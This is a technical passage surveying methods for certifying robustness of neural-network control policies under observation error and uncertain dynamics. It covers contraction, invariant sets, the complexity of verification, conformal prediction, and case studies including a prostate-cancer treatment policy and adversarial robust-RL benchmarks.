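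Whether a loop contracts depends on how we measure distance. Suppose x′ = 0.5x + 2y and y′ = 0.5y, and we measure distance by the larger of the two components. One step can stretch a distance by a factor of 2.5. If we instead count each unit of y as ten, the same step shrinks every distance to at most 70% of its previous value. This measure gives errors in y more weight because they later become larger errors in x.

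*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) trains a neural controller together with a measure of distance that can vary across states. A verifier checks contraction over a whole region of states, and the training loss includes the result, so training can improve the proof as well as the controller.

The check also loses correlations. If x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives x − x a range from −1 to 1, because it treats the two copies of x as independent. To prove contraction, Harapanahalli and colleagues need to show that a quantity is never positive. In their small example, the usual formula gives a range from −5.75 to 1.5, so the proof fails. Grouping the terms differently gives an equivalent formula with a range from −5 to 0, which is enough for the proof.

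Training the controller and verifying the region took less than ten minutes for a quadrotor with ten state components, not counting compile time. The proof checks 2ⁿ extreme cases for n components, which is 1,024 for the quadrotor, while the obvious method would check more than 10³⁰. But 20 components would require about a million cases, and 30 about a billion.

Their equations include neither sensor error nor a disturbance, but both are easy to add once a loop contracts at rate λ. If together they push the system by at most D per second in the learned measure, the distance from the nominal run stays below D/λ, as long as the runs and the shortest paths between them stay inside the verified region. A joint certificate would require contraction for every model in the uncertainty set.

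Stronger feedback can lower a but raise k. Suppose a robot corrects a fraction g of its measured distance from the target at each step, so that s′ = s − g(s + e) + d. For g between 0 and 1, the long-run radius is ε + w/g, so raising g reduces the effect of the disturbance but cannot bring the radius below the sensor error ε. With ε = 0.3 and w = 0.1, the radius is 0.8 for g = 0.2 and 0.4 for g = 1. If the robot overcorrects with g = 1.5, the radius rises to 1.1.

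Some tasks also require nearby runs to separate. If a robot should pass a pillar on the left from one starting position and on the right from one right beside it, its policy cannot make runs contract toward each other everywhere.

A less strict approach is to penalise large reachable sets during training. Shen and Chou do this while gradually increasing the horizon and the size of the errors. Similar training gave VSRL its long proofs but lowered its reward on most tasks.

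### Proving one step for the whole episode

A run that starts in an invariant set never leaves it, because from every state in the set, the next state is also in the set under every allowed error. Verifying one step is therefore enough for an episode of any length, as it was for the cart with the better sensor.

In the recursion, a ball of radius r around a fixed target is invariant if ar + kε + w ≤ r. For a = 0.9 and the errors in the table, r = 0.2 is large enough. If the reward at the target is 1 and L = 1, the robot receives at least 0.8 at every step, so an episode of 1,000 steps has a certified return of 800. This bound assumes the worst state in the set at every step, which may be too pessimistic if the robot is rarely in that state. A walking robot has no fixed target, so its set would have to follow the repeating motion of its gait.

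A loose one-step bound makes invariance harder to prove, but the looseness doesn't build up over time. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (2025) can therefore use simple boxes to bound one step of a neural model. A set is control invariant if some allowed command can always keep the system inside it, so a certificate for a fixed policy would still have to check that policy's own commands.

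The main difficulty is finding a suitable set. A car close to a wall may be safe at low speed, but no command can save it at high speed, so a set that allows every speed at every position is not invariant. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) starts with a chosen safe set and trains a controller to make it invariant. Training succeeded after 625 iterations for a simple system with a position and a velocity, even though the safe set was not convex. The controller receives the true state, and the paper says it is unclear how to choose a suitable set for learned or general dynamics.

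An invariant set also does nothing about errors outside the assumed limits, and a longer run still has more chances to meet one.

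## Which parts of the joint problem are computationally hard?

Designing the best policy is the hardest part. Checking a fixed policy over a fixed number of steps is easier, but it can still take exponential time if the policy is a neural network or if the uncertainty set links different states.

A problem is in NP if a short hint makes a "yes" answer quick to check, as a failing input does for the question "can this policy fail?" The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and every known algorithm for them takes exponential time on some inputs. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as these. PSPACE-complete problems are probably harder still, and NEXP-complete problems provably need more than polynomial time. No algorithm solves an undecidable problem correctly in every case.

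| Task | Setting | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Check a fixed policy | One decision of a ReLU network | NP-complete |
| Check a fixed policy | ReLU network in a loop, with time measured against the number of steps | NP-complete |
| Check a fixed policy | The same loop, with the number of steps given in binary digits | NEXP-complete |
| Check a fixed policy | The same loop, with no limit on steps | Undecidable |
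| Check a fixed policy | Finite model, rectangular set | Polynomial for a fixed discount factor |
| Check a fixed policy | Finite model, general convex set | NP-hard |
| Design a policy | Finite model, visible state, convex rectangular set | Polynomial for a fixed discount factor |
| Design a policy | Partial observation, limited number of steps | PSPACE-complete |
| Design a policy | Partial observation, no limit on steps | Undecidable |

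### One decision of a neural network

Once we fix whether each ReLU unit passes its input on or outputs zero, the network is a linear function, and we can use a linear program to check quickly whether a bad output is possible. The problem is hard because the number of combinations doubles with every unit.

Katz and colleagues published the NP-completeness result in 2017, but their proof had gaps. It relied on guessing a real-valued input, which doesn't work without a limit on how long the numbers are, as *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) points out. Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) by guessing one bit for each ReLU and solving the rest with a linear program.

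Limiting only a network's depth or only its width is generally not enough to make verification tractable. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves hardness for networks with only two layers, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) proves it for networks with at most four neurons in each layer. Verification takes polynomial time for networks of width 1, but its complexity for width 2 is still open.

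Even approximating a network's worst output can be NP-hard. Bournez and colleagues show this for any fixed error below 1/4 when outputs lie between 0 and 1. Fast methods such as CROWN always give a sound bound, but unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a bound this close on every network.

For smooth units such as the sigmoid, it is not even clear that an exact algorithm exists. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) proves that one exists for networks of any depth if Schanuel's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is true. Without the conjecture, the proof covers only networks with one hidden layer, and e raised to the power of each bias in that layer must be rational. Ordinary stored biases are rational, and e raised to a nonzero rational power is always irrational, so they meet this condition only if they are zero. The problem becomes decidable if we allow a small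 tolerance in every constraint, but it is probably still hard, since Bournez and colleagues prove that verification with a tolerance on the output is NP-complete for common smooth units.

### A whole episode

In an episode, the same network acts repeatedly. Bournez and colleagues study a ReLU network that receives its own output as its next input, and show that such a loop can simulate any computer program. How hard the loop is to check depends on the limit on the number of steps. The problem is NP-complete if running time is measured against the number of steps. It is NEXP-complete if running time is measured against the length of the limit written in binary, because a short binary number can describe an enormous number of steps. Without a limit, the problem is undecidable.

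*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves that it is undecidable whether a neural-network controller and its environment will reach a target state. In the proof, the next state is simply the controller's output. The state has three numbers, which hold the current line of a simple program and the values of its two counters. The network carries out one line at each step, so the system reaches the target state exactly when the program stops, and no algorithm can determine whether every such program stops. The result holds even with one starting state and no errors of any kind.

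Schilling and Zimmermann also describe a class of environments for which the problem is semi-decidable. For these, an algorithm will eventually find a failure if there is one, but it may run forever if the system is safe.

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) studies neural policies in environments where an action can have several possible results and the agent sees only part of the state. It proves that every property over a fixed number of steps is decidable if a finite combination of linear inequalities can describe the policy, the environment and the observations. ReLU policies, including those with memory, can be described this way.

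Their observation function is fixed, but we can include sensor error by making it part of the state. For the cart on its rail, the state becomes the pair (s, e), the reading is s + e, and the environment picks a new e within its limits at every step. We can also include the uncertain gain, because a command of u metres to the right moves the cart between 0.8u and 1.2u, and both limits are linear in u. Joint safety over a fixed number of steps is therefore decidable for the cart. If the state also includes the reward collected so far, and the reward is piecewise linear, the same argument applies to the lowest undiscounted return of any run.

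This works for a gain that may change at every step. If the gain is unknown but constant, it has to be stored as part of the state, and the distance travelled is then a product of two unknowns. The problem is still decidable for a fixed number of steps because it involves only polynomials, but general algorithms for polynomials are much slower.

### Uncertainty sets that link different states

Evaluating a fixed policy in a finite model takes polynomial time if the uncertainty set is rectangular and the discount factor is fixed. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed in 2013 that evaluation is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets.

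Grand-Clément gives a proof based on round trips, adapted from work by Goh and colleagues. The states are cities, and some pairs of cities have a road between them. The agent starts in its home city, has no choices, and earns 1 whenever it is there. The adversary picks the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities of arriving at each city must also add up to 1. This condition links the states, so the set of allowed probabilities isn't rectangular.

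The adversary tries to make the agent return home as rarely as possible. Its best possible outcome is a tour that visits every city once before returning. With ten cities and γ = 0.9, such a tour gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 1.54. The worst-case return is this low exactly when such a tour exists, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete.

### Why observation error makes memory necessary

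In a robust MDP with a convex rectangular set, the best policy needs only the current state. Suppose a robot can reach the same spot by two routes. It sees its true position, so it knows it is at the same spot either way. The adversary also has the same options from there, because its earlier choices don't restrict its later ones. So the best way to continue is the same after both routes.

With observation error, the same reading can come from different positions, and earlier readings help to narrow them down. Suppose the robot's camera may be off by up to 0.2 metres and reads 2.0 metres to the stairs. The true distance is then between 1.8 and 2.2 metres. The robot drives exactly 0.5 metres, which leaves between 1.3 and 1.7, and the camera now reads 1.2. This reading alone allows any distance from 1.0 to 1.4 metres, but combined with the first it allows only 1.3 to 1.4. A policy with memory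 can therefore plan for stairs at least 1.3 metres away, instead of the 1.0 metre that a policy without memory has to plan for.

An uncertain floor makes the old reading less useful. If the robot may have driven anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 metres, the two readings together guarantee only 1.2 metres. Memory still helps, but the policy must now track both errors.

Memory can also help when the agent sees the true state, if the uncertainty set is not convex. In an example from Grand-Clément, only one of two actions leads to a reward, and the agent doesn't know which. The agent returns to the start after each attempt, and the rewarding action stays the same. A policy with memory can try one action at random and then always use the one that works. For γ = 0.9, its worst-case return is 4.29, compared with 2.37 for the best policy without memory. If the set also includes all mixtures of the two cases,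 the adversary can give both actions a 50% chance of success, and memory no longer helps.

### Searching over policies with memory

Memory greatly increases the number of possible policies. If a sensor can give ten different readings, the decision after the twentieth reading may depend on which of 10²⁰ sequences occurred. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best policy for a POMDP over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete.

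A policy can replace its history with a belief, which is the probability of each state given everything seen so far. The belief contains all the information needed to choose the best action, but Bovy and colleagues note that using it turns a finite model into one with infinitely many states. Galesloot and colleagues say that calculations over beliefs work only for small robust POMDPs.

Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that the problem is undecidable without a limit on the number of steps, meaning that no algorithm can always tell whether some policy reaches its goal with more than a given probability. Discounting makes an approximate answer possible because late rewards contribute little to the return. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, all rewards after step 917 together add less than 0.01. The best policy for the first 917 steps is therefore nearly optimal, although finding it may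 still take far too long.

Robust versions are at least as hard, since an ordinary POMDP is a robust POMDP whose uncertainty set contains only one model.

Some versions without probabilities are decidable even for endless runs. Suppose a finite model lists the possible next states and the possible readings, and no run may ever fail. The policy then only needs to remember the set of states that are still possible. A model with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 such sets, about a million for 20 states and about 10³⁰ for 100.

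Limiting the memory also leaves a finite number of deterministic controllers to search, but with five memory nodes, three actions and four readings, there are still about 2 × 10¹⁶ of them. Galesloot and colleagues therefore train a network to generate candidate controllers, and they calculate the worst case only for those candidates.

### What Hamilton–Jacobi methods would need

At 100 points per dimension, a Hamilton–Jacobi grid needs 10⁸ values for four dimensions and 10²⁰ for ten. Lin and colleagues solved the lunar rover's grid, which had four dimensions including time, in about 20 seconds. At the same speed, a ten-dimensional grid would take more than 600,000 years to solve, and storing it at four bytes per value would take 400 million terabytes.

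For a fixed controller, adding a disturbance or a sensor error doesn't add dimensions to the state grid, because the calculation finds the worst case separately at each grid point. A more realistic error model can add dimensions. For example, if the errors in the rover's three estimates can only drift gradually, the current value of each error has to become part of the state, and the grid grows from 10⁶ points to 10¹².

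According to Lin and colleagues, designing a controller that doesn't see the true state would require a new kind of value function. One possibility is to give a value to each set of states the robot might be in, since the controller must choose a single command that works for all of them. If each set is enclosed in a box, the rover needs an upper and a lower limit for each of its three state components, which makes six dimensions, or seven with time. At the same speed, the calculation would take more than seven months. It would also have to account for every later reading that could shrink the box.

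A neural network can store the value function without a grid, and Lin and colleagues suggest learning-based tools for larger systems. But a learned value may be wrong in untested states. A network verifier could restore the guarantee by checking the necessary inequalities over the whole state space, but verifying networks is also computationally hard in the worst case.

### Why images are harder than positions

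A position error is easy to describe, for example as no more than 0.2 metres. But a small colour image of 640 × 480 pixels contains 921,600 numbers, and no simple formula describes all the ways glare, dirt or rain can change them.

The usual formula defines a set of images in which each pixel can change by up to ε. This set includes random patterns that no camera would produce but leaves out many ordinary changes. For example, when a camera views a floor with narrow black and white stripes, a slight camera movement changes some pixels from black to white. To include this change, ε has to cover the full range from black to white, and the set then contains every possible image.

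Lin and colleagues avoid the problem by bounding the error in the estimated position instead of the change in the image. This keeps the calculation small, but the only evidence for the bound comes from test images. The taxiing study by ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues uses a generative model to describe the images themselves. The verifier then has to analyse the units of the image generator as well as those of the controller.

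### Does worst-case hardness make certification impractical?

Worst-case hardness shows only that some systems are hard to check, so it doesn't by itself make certification impractical. Bournez and colleagues say their analysis doesn't explain how verifiers perform on trained networks. They say the running time in practice depends mainly on the number of unstable units, which are units whose input may be either positive or negative.

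For example, a policy with 64 ReLUs evaluates 768 of them over 12 steps. Each can be active or inactive, which gives about 10²³¹ combinations, far too many to check. But if quickly computed bounds determine the sign of the input to all but 20, only about a million combinations remain. Hosseini and colleagues use this idea to simplify their exact calculations. On tasks from standard reinforcement learning libraries, their methods were up to ten times faster than earlier ones.

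The systems in the hardness proofs also behave very differently from a well-controlled robot. In the loop that Bournez and colleagues construct, reading a new digit of the stored program multiplies any error by 4. A rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ would exceed 1 after 27 such steps, so the construction works only with exact arithmetic. They believe loops that never magnify errors are easier to check, but haven't proved it. If a loop has no outside errors and shrinks distances by 10% per step, all runs from a region 1 metre wide end up within 0.01 metres of the same point after 44 steps. A check with that tolerance only needs to examine those steps and the final point.

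Undecidability doesn't prevent proofs for particular systems either. An invariant set was enough for a proof about the cart with the better sensor, and Hosseini and colleagues also use invariants to prove properties of neural policies over unbounded time.

Hardness still matters because a fast method must give something up. For example, an exact calculation would remove the looseness from CAROL's boxes, but the number of combinations to consider could double with every unstable unit at every step.

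For a fixed policy, the joint problem is manageable in a finite model with a rectangular uncertainty set, on a grid with few dimensions, or over a short horizon. The problem sizes below come from published tests, most of which included only one of the two errors.

| Method | Reported scale | Guarantee it keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust value iteration, by Kraske and colleagues | 1.5 million states in 31 minutes | Worst-case return to within about 10⁻⁷ | Errors that several states share |
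| Hamilton–Jacobi grid, by Lin and colleagues | 10⁸ values in 20 seconds, after 30 minutes of network verification | Safety, apart from numerical error on the grid | Systems with many dimensions |
| Linear bounds, by Everett and colleagues | 270 state components in 25 seconds | Sound reachable sets | Tightness |
| Exact piecewise-linear check, by Hosseini and colleagues | Up to ten times faster than earlier methods | Exact answer for a fixed number of steps | Long horizons and large networks, in the worst case |

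## What can sampling and robust training show when no proof is available?

Sampling can bound a policy's average performance or failure rate when sensor errors and environments follow a stated distribution. Robust training can produce policies that do better under the attacks people have tried. Neither bounds the worst case, but both work on systems too large for an exact calculation, and sampling is no harder when observations and dynamics are both uncertain than when only one is.

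### What 1,000 episodes without a failure prove

Suppose engineers draw a floor and a sequence of sensor errors at random, run one episode of a fixed policy, and repeat this N times independently. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is about 5% for N = 1,000 and p = 0.003. So after 1,000 episodes without a failure, the engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.3%. This upper limit is roughly 3/N, so showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million episodes without a failure.

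For returns between 0 and R, Hoeffding's inequality gives a similar bound. With confidence 1 − δ, the true mean is at least the sample average minus

R · √( ln(1/δ) / (2N) ).

With 1,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the deduction is 3.9% of R, however large the policy's network is. But the engineers must choose the policy before the test. If they try 100 policies on the same episodes and keep one that never failed, the 95% upper limit on its failure probability rises from 0.3% to about 0.76%.

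The limit applies only to the distribution the engineers sampled. Suppose one floor in 1,000 has an oil patch on which the robot always falls. The failure rate is then 0.1%, and 1,000 episodes have a 37% chance of missing the oil. In a warehouse where one floor in ten has oil, the robot falls in 10% of runs, and an adversary who can choose the floor can make it fall every time. Random simulations of the lunar rover missed many unsafe states for the same reason. CAROL's theorem is also probabilistic, but CAROL samples only the noise and computes the worst sensor error for each draw.

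### Limits on perception error from conformal prediction

Reachability proofs need a limit on the camera's error, and conformal prediction can derive one from test runs. Engineers give each of n runs a score, such as the largest error in the estimated position at any step. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and use the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the limit. With 99 runs and α = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest score. A new run's score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when added to the other 99, so it stays within the limit with probability at least 95%.

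This argument needs no formula for the distribution of errors, but the scores must be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution (*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). Scores from independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable.

Scoring whole runs keeps the limit useful for long episodes. If engineers instead set a separate 95% limit for each of 20 steps, the 5% chances of exceeding each limit could add up to 100%. The whole-run limit's 95% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. About one in 20 calibration sets of 99 runs gives a limit that covers less than 91% of future runs.

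If a reachability proof shows that the robot is safe for every error within the limit, at least 95% of runs under the calibration conditions are safe. Changing the controller can invalidate this guarantee, because a more cautious robot takes different routes and sees different images, so its camera errors may have a different distribution. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction* compares each run's score before and after the change, under the same random events. If the change never raises a score by more than Δ, adding Δ to the limit preserves the guarantee.

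### When the sensors and the dynamics both change

Conformal guarantees weaken when the distribution changes after calibration. If the new distribution is within ρ of the old one in total variation, the limit still holds with probability at least 1 − α − ρ. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves this for an optimisation problem, but the argument does not depend on the application.

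The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) covers systems whose dynamics and random inputs both differ from those in calibration. It assumes a bound on the f-divergence between the old and new distributions of whole trajectories, as do *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) and *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025). The guarantees therefore cover both changes at once, but they require a known bound on the combined effect.

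We can estimate the effect with the coupling argument used earlier for a wrong kernel. Suppose the distribution of each reading and of each next state changes by at most 0.0001 in total variation. Over 200 steps, the old and new runs agree with probability at least 0.9999⁴⁰⁰, or 0.961, so ρ is 0.039. A 95% limit then covers at least 91% of new runs, and engineers can restore 95% by calibrating for 98.9%. If both changes are twice as large, ρ is 0.077, and no limit based on the calibration scores can guarantee 95%, because up to 7.7% of new runs may be unlike any in calibration.

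One cause can also change both distributions. Fog, for example, may degrade the camera's images and make other drivers behave differently. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists traffic density and road visibility among the changes that can invalidate a safety guarantee for automated driving.

### An aircraft test with both errors in the same runs

In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) tested a conformal safety filter on a simulated F-16 engine. A trained policy sets the throttle to reach a target airspeed. The filter predicts the airspeed up to six steps ahead, adds a conformal margin for prediction error, and changes the throttle if the aircraft might miss its target.

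In the hardest test, the aircraft had to stay within 2% of the target speed for the last five seconds of a run. The simulator used a different aerodynamic model from the one in training, limited the throttle, added sensor noise and delay, and changed the target partway through. The policy met the requirement in 60% of runs without a filter, 75% with a simpler filter that only limited how fast the throttle could change, and 95% with the conformal filter.

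Each figure comes from only 20 runs. With 19 successes in 20 runs, we can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is at least 78%. If the two filters were equally good, the conformal one would still do this much better by chance about 9% of the time.

The conformal calculation does not support Beirami and Islam's description of the result as a strong probabilistic guarantee under distribution shift. They calibrated the margin on runs of the unfiltered policy under normal conditions and do not limit how far the hardest test departs from those conditions. Even under normal conditions, the margin is meant to cover only 70% of one-step prediction errors. If the errors were independent, it would cover all six steps about 12% of the time.

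### A cancer treatment policy

*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies reinforcement learning to treatment schedules for metastatic prostate cancer. The drug abiraterone suppresses drug-sensitive cancer cells but not resistant ones. If treatment never stops, the sensitive cells die out and the resistant cells grow without competition. An existing protocol, AT50, therefore pauses the drug when prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood marker of tumour size, falls below half its pretreatment level, and resumes it when PSA returns to its pretreatment level.

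The simulator follows the numbers of sensitive cells S and resistant cells R:

dS/dt = r_S · S · ( 1 − (S + R) / (κ(1 − λu)) ),

dR/dt = r_R · R · ( 1 − (αS + R) / κ ).

Here u is 1 during treatment and 0 otherwise, r_S and r_R are growth rates, and κ is the largest number of cells the body can support. Treatment cuts the capacity for sensitive cells by the fraction λ = 0.95. With α = 6, each sensitive cell slows the growth of resistant cells as much as six resistant cells would.

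Each month, for up to 65 months, the learned policy takes the history of PSA readings as input and outputs whether to treat. Its return is the number of months before the tumour reaches 120% of its original size. Xie and colleagues trained one policy with exact readings and fixed dynamics, and another with random PSA errors of up to about 20%. They trained a third against an adversary that could change the competition and growth parameters every month. The table gives the mean progression-free time in months for 1,000 simulated patients.

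| Policy | No errors | PSA errors | Adversary sets dynamics in 25% of months | Adversary sets dynamics every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous treatment | 15.81 | 15.81 | 15.68 | 12.72 |
| AT50 | 29.58 | 16.46 | 17.92 | 11.65 |
| Learned without errors | 50.35 | 32.96 | 39.12 | 17.46 |
| Learned with PSA errors | 45.94 | 44.49 | 40.91 | 18.80 |
| Learned against changed dynamics | 48.77 | 38.65 | 46.57 | 23.26 |

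Without errors, the learned policy beat AT50 by more than 20 months while using the drug in about the same share of months. Under AT50, 28.4% of patients did more than three months worse than they would have under continuous treatment, compared with 0.2% under the learned policy.

Errors in PSA readings removed nearly all of AT50's advantage over continuous treatment. The protocol restarts the drug when PSA returns to its original value, so a reading that's too low can delay the restart until the tumour has passed the 120% limit. Training with such errors lost 4.4 months when the readings were exact but gained 11.5 months when they were not. Training against changed dynamics lost only 1.6 months under normal conditions and gained 7.5 months when the adversary controlled a quarter of the months.

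Xie and colleagues tested each policy against the error it had not trained for, but they report no test with both errors in the same episodes. The two errors could easily make each other worse. If a low reading delays the drug by a month, the sensitive cells can grow by up to 79% in that month at the normal growth rate, and by up to 111% at the fastest rate allowed under the simulator's altered dynamics.

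### Average patients and worst cases

Xie and colleagues prove two generalisation theorems about the policy with the highest average return on N sampled patients. With high probability, that policy's average return over the whole population is close to the best that any policy in the class could achieve. Neither theorem includes an adversary, and a policy could meet both guarantees while failing badly for one patient in 100.

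The first theorem requires finite sets of states, readings and actions, and its guaranteed gap depends on the number of possible histories. With only ten possible PSA readings, 65 monthly decisions produce about 2 × 10⁸⁴ histories, so no realistic number of patients would make the bound useful. The second theorem avoids this dependence on the number of histories by assuming that a small change in a patient's parameters changes the return only slightly. Xie and colleagues show that this holds if a small parameter change also changes the transition probabilities only slightly in total variation. Their tumour model has no randomness, so even a tiny change in growth rate leads to a different next state, which is the largest possible change in total variation, as with the cart's gain. Their argument therefore doesn't show that the second theorem applies to this simulator.

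Hoeffding's inequality gives a more useful result. Xie and colleagues trained three versions of the error-free policy, and each averaged at least 50.32 months on the 1,000 test patients. The inequality allows a sampling error of 2.5 months, so for each version the average over the simulated population is at least 47.8 months with 95% confidence.

Xie and colleagues trained a neural network to play the adversary and point out that a better one could push the scores lower, so their results are not lower bounds on the worst case. Their figures suggest that the trained adversaries were not always strong. AT50 averaged 19.04 months when the dynamics varied at random, but 19.13 when an adversary controlled 10% of the months. A perfect adversary would do at least as much harm as random variation, because it could also choose at random. The difference is small enough to be sampling noise, but the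 trained adversary evidently did no measurable harm.

The gain from training also depends on which dynamics are used in testing. The adversary could choose from the 32 sets of parameters it had used during training. When it controlled every month, training against changed dynamics gained 5.8 months over the policy learned without errors. When it chose from 32 new sets instead, the gain fell to 1.9 months.

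### Robust training and stronger attacks

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization under Dynamics Uncertainty*, warn that the worst dynamics may lie between the sampled models. Their method instead considers every distribution of next states within a Kullback–Leibler divergence ε of the training simulator. If V is the value of the next state, the worst average is the maximum over η > 0 of

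−(1/η) · log E[ exp(−ηV) ] − ε/η,

where the expectation uses the training simulator. For example, if the next state is a failure with probability 1%, a budget of ε = 0.01 lets an adversary raise this to about 2.7%. Any η would give a valid lower bound if V and the expectation were exact. In practice, a neural network estimates V and the method estimates the expectation from a few samples, so the result is a training target and not a certificate.

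Schott and colleagues train against attacks weaker than the worst case, on either observations or dynamics, so that the agent can still learn. If the best achievable return is 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst one, a setting of 0.3 allows only attacks under which the agent can still achieve at least 44. This training may work well, but a good score against these attacks is little evidence of how the agent would perform against stronger ones.

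*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) reports that early defences failed against later, stronger attackers that learned to reduce long-term reward. These defences kept single actions stable but had no practical way to find such attacks.

In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) ran one of the largest tests of this kind. They attacked the observations of simulated walking robots with 2,328 trained attackers for each method and robot, compared with at most 216 in the earlier work they cite. The attacks took about 33,000 hours of processor time. In the table, SA-Reg and WocaR-RL are earlier training methods, and Andam et al. developed the RaC methods.

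| Robot | Training method | Return without attack | Lowest return under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | WocaR-RL | 5,666 | −89 |
| HalfCheetah | RaC-SA | 4,983 | 4,802 |
| Hopper | RaC-Radial | 2,617 | 1,487 |
| Walker2d | SA-Reg | 6,129 | 401 |
| Walker2d | RaC-Radial | 5,585 | 4,644 |

The RaC methods limit how much return the policy may lose under attack, using an upper bound on that loss. The simplest version of the bound is

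2 · r_max / (1 − γ)² · D,

where r_max is the largest reward in absolute value and D is the average total variation distance between the policy's actions with and without the attack. For γ = 0.99, this exceeds the largest possible loss as soon as D passes 0.01. Training also replaces r_max with the largest reward, in absolute value, in the runs collected with the current policy, and leaves out some terms of the full bound, so it doesn't certify the final policy.

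The returns under attack may also overstate how robust the policies are. Andam and colleagues average only the middle half of the episodes, which leaves out the worst quarter, and they report the policy that did best under attack among several candidates. The return also depends on the type of attacker. One family of attackers lowered the return of a HalfCheetah policy trained with RaC-Radial to 4,681, while another lowered it to 3,728.

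The return under any attack is an upper bound on the worst-case return V(π), apart from sampling error, because the true worst case is at least as bad. None of the 2,328 attackers could change the dynamics, and the adversary in the cancer study could not change the PSA readings. An attacker that controlled both observations and dynamics might find failures that all these tests missed.
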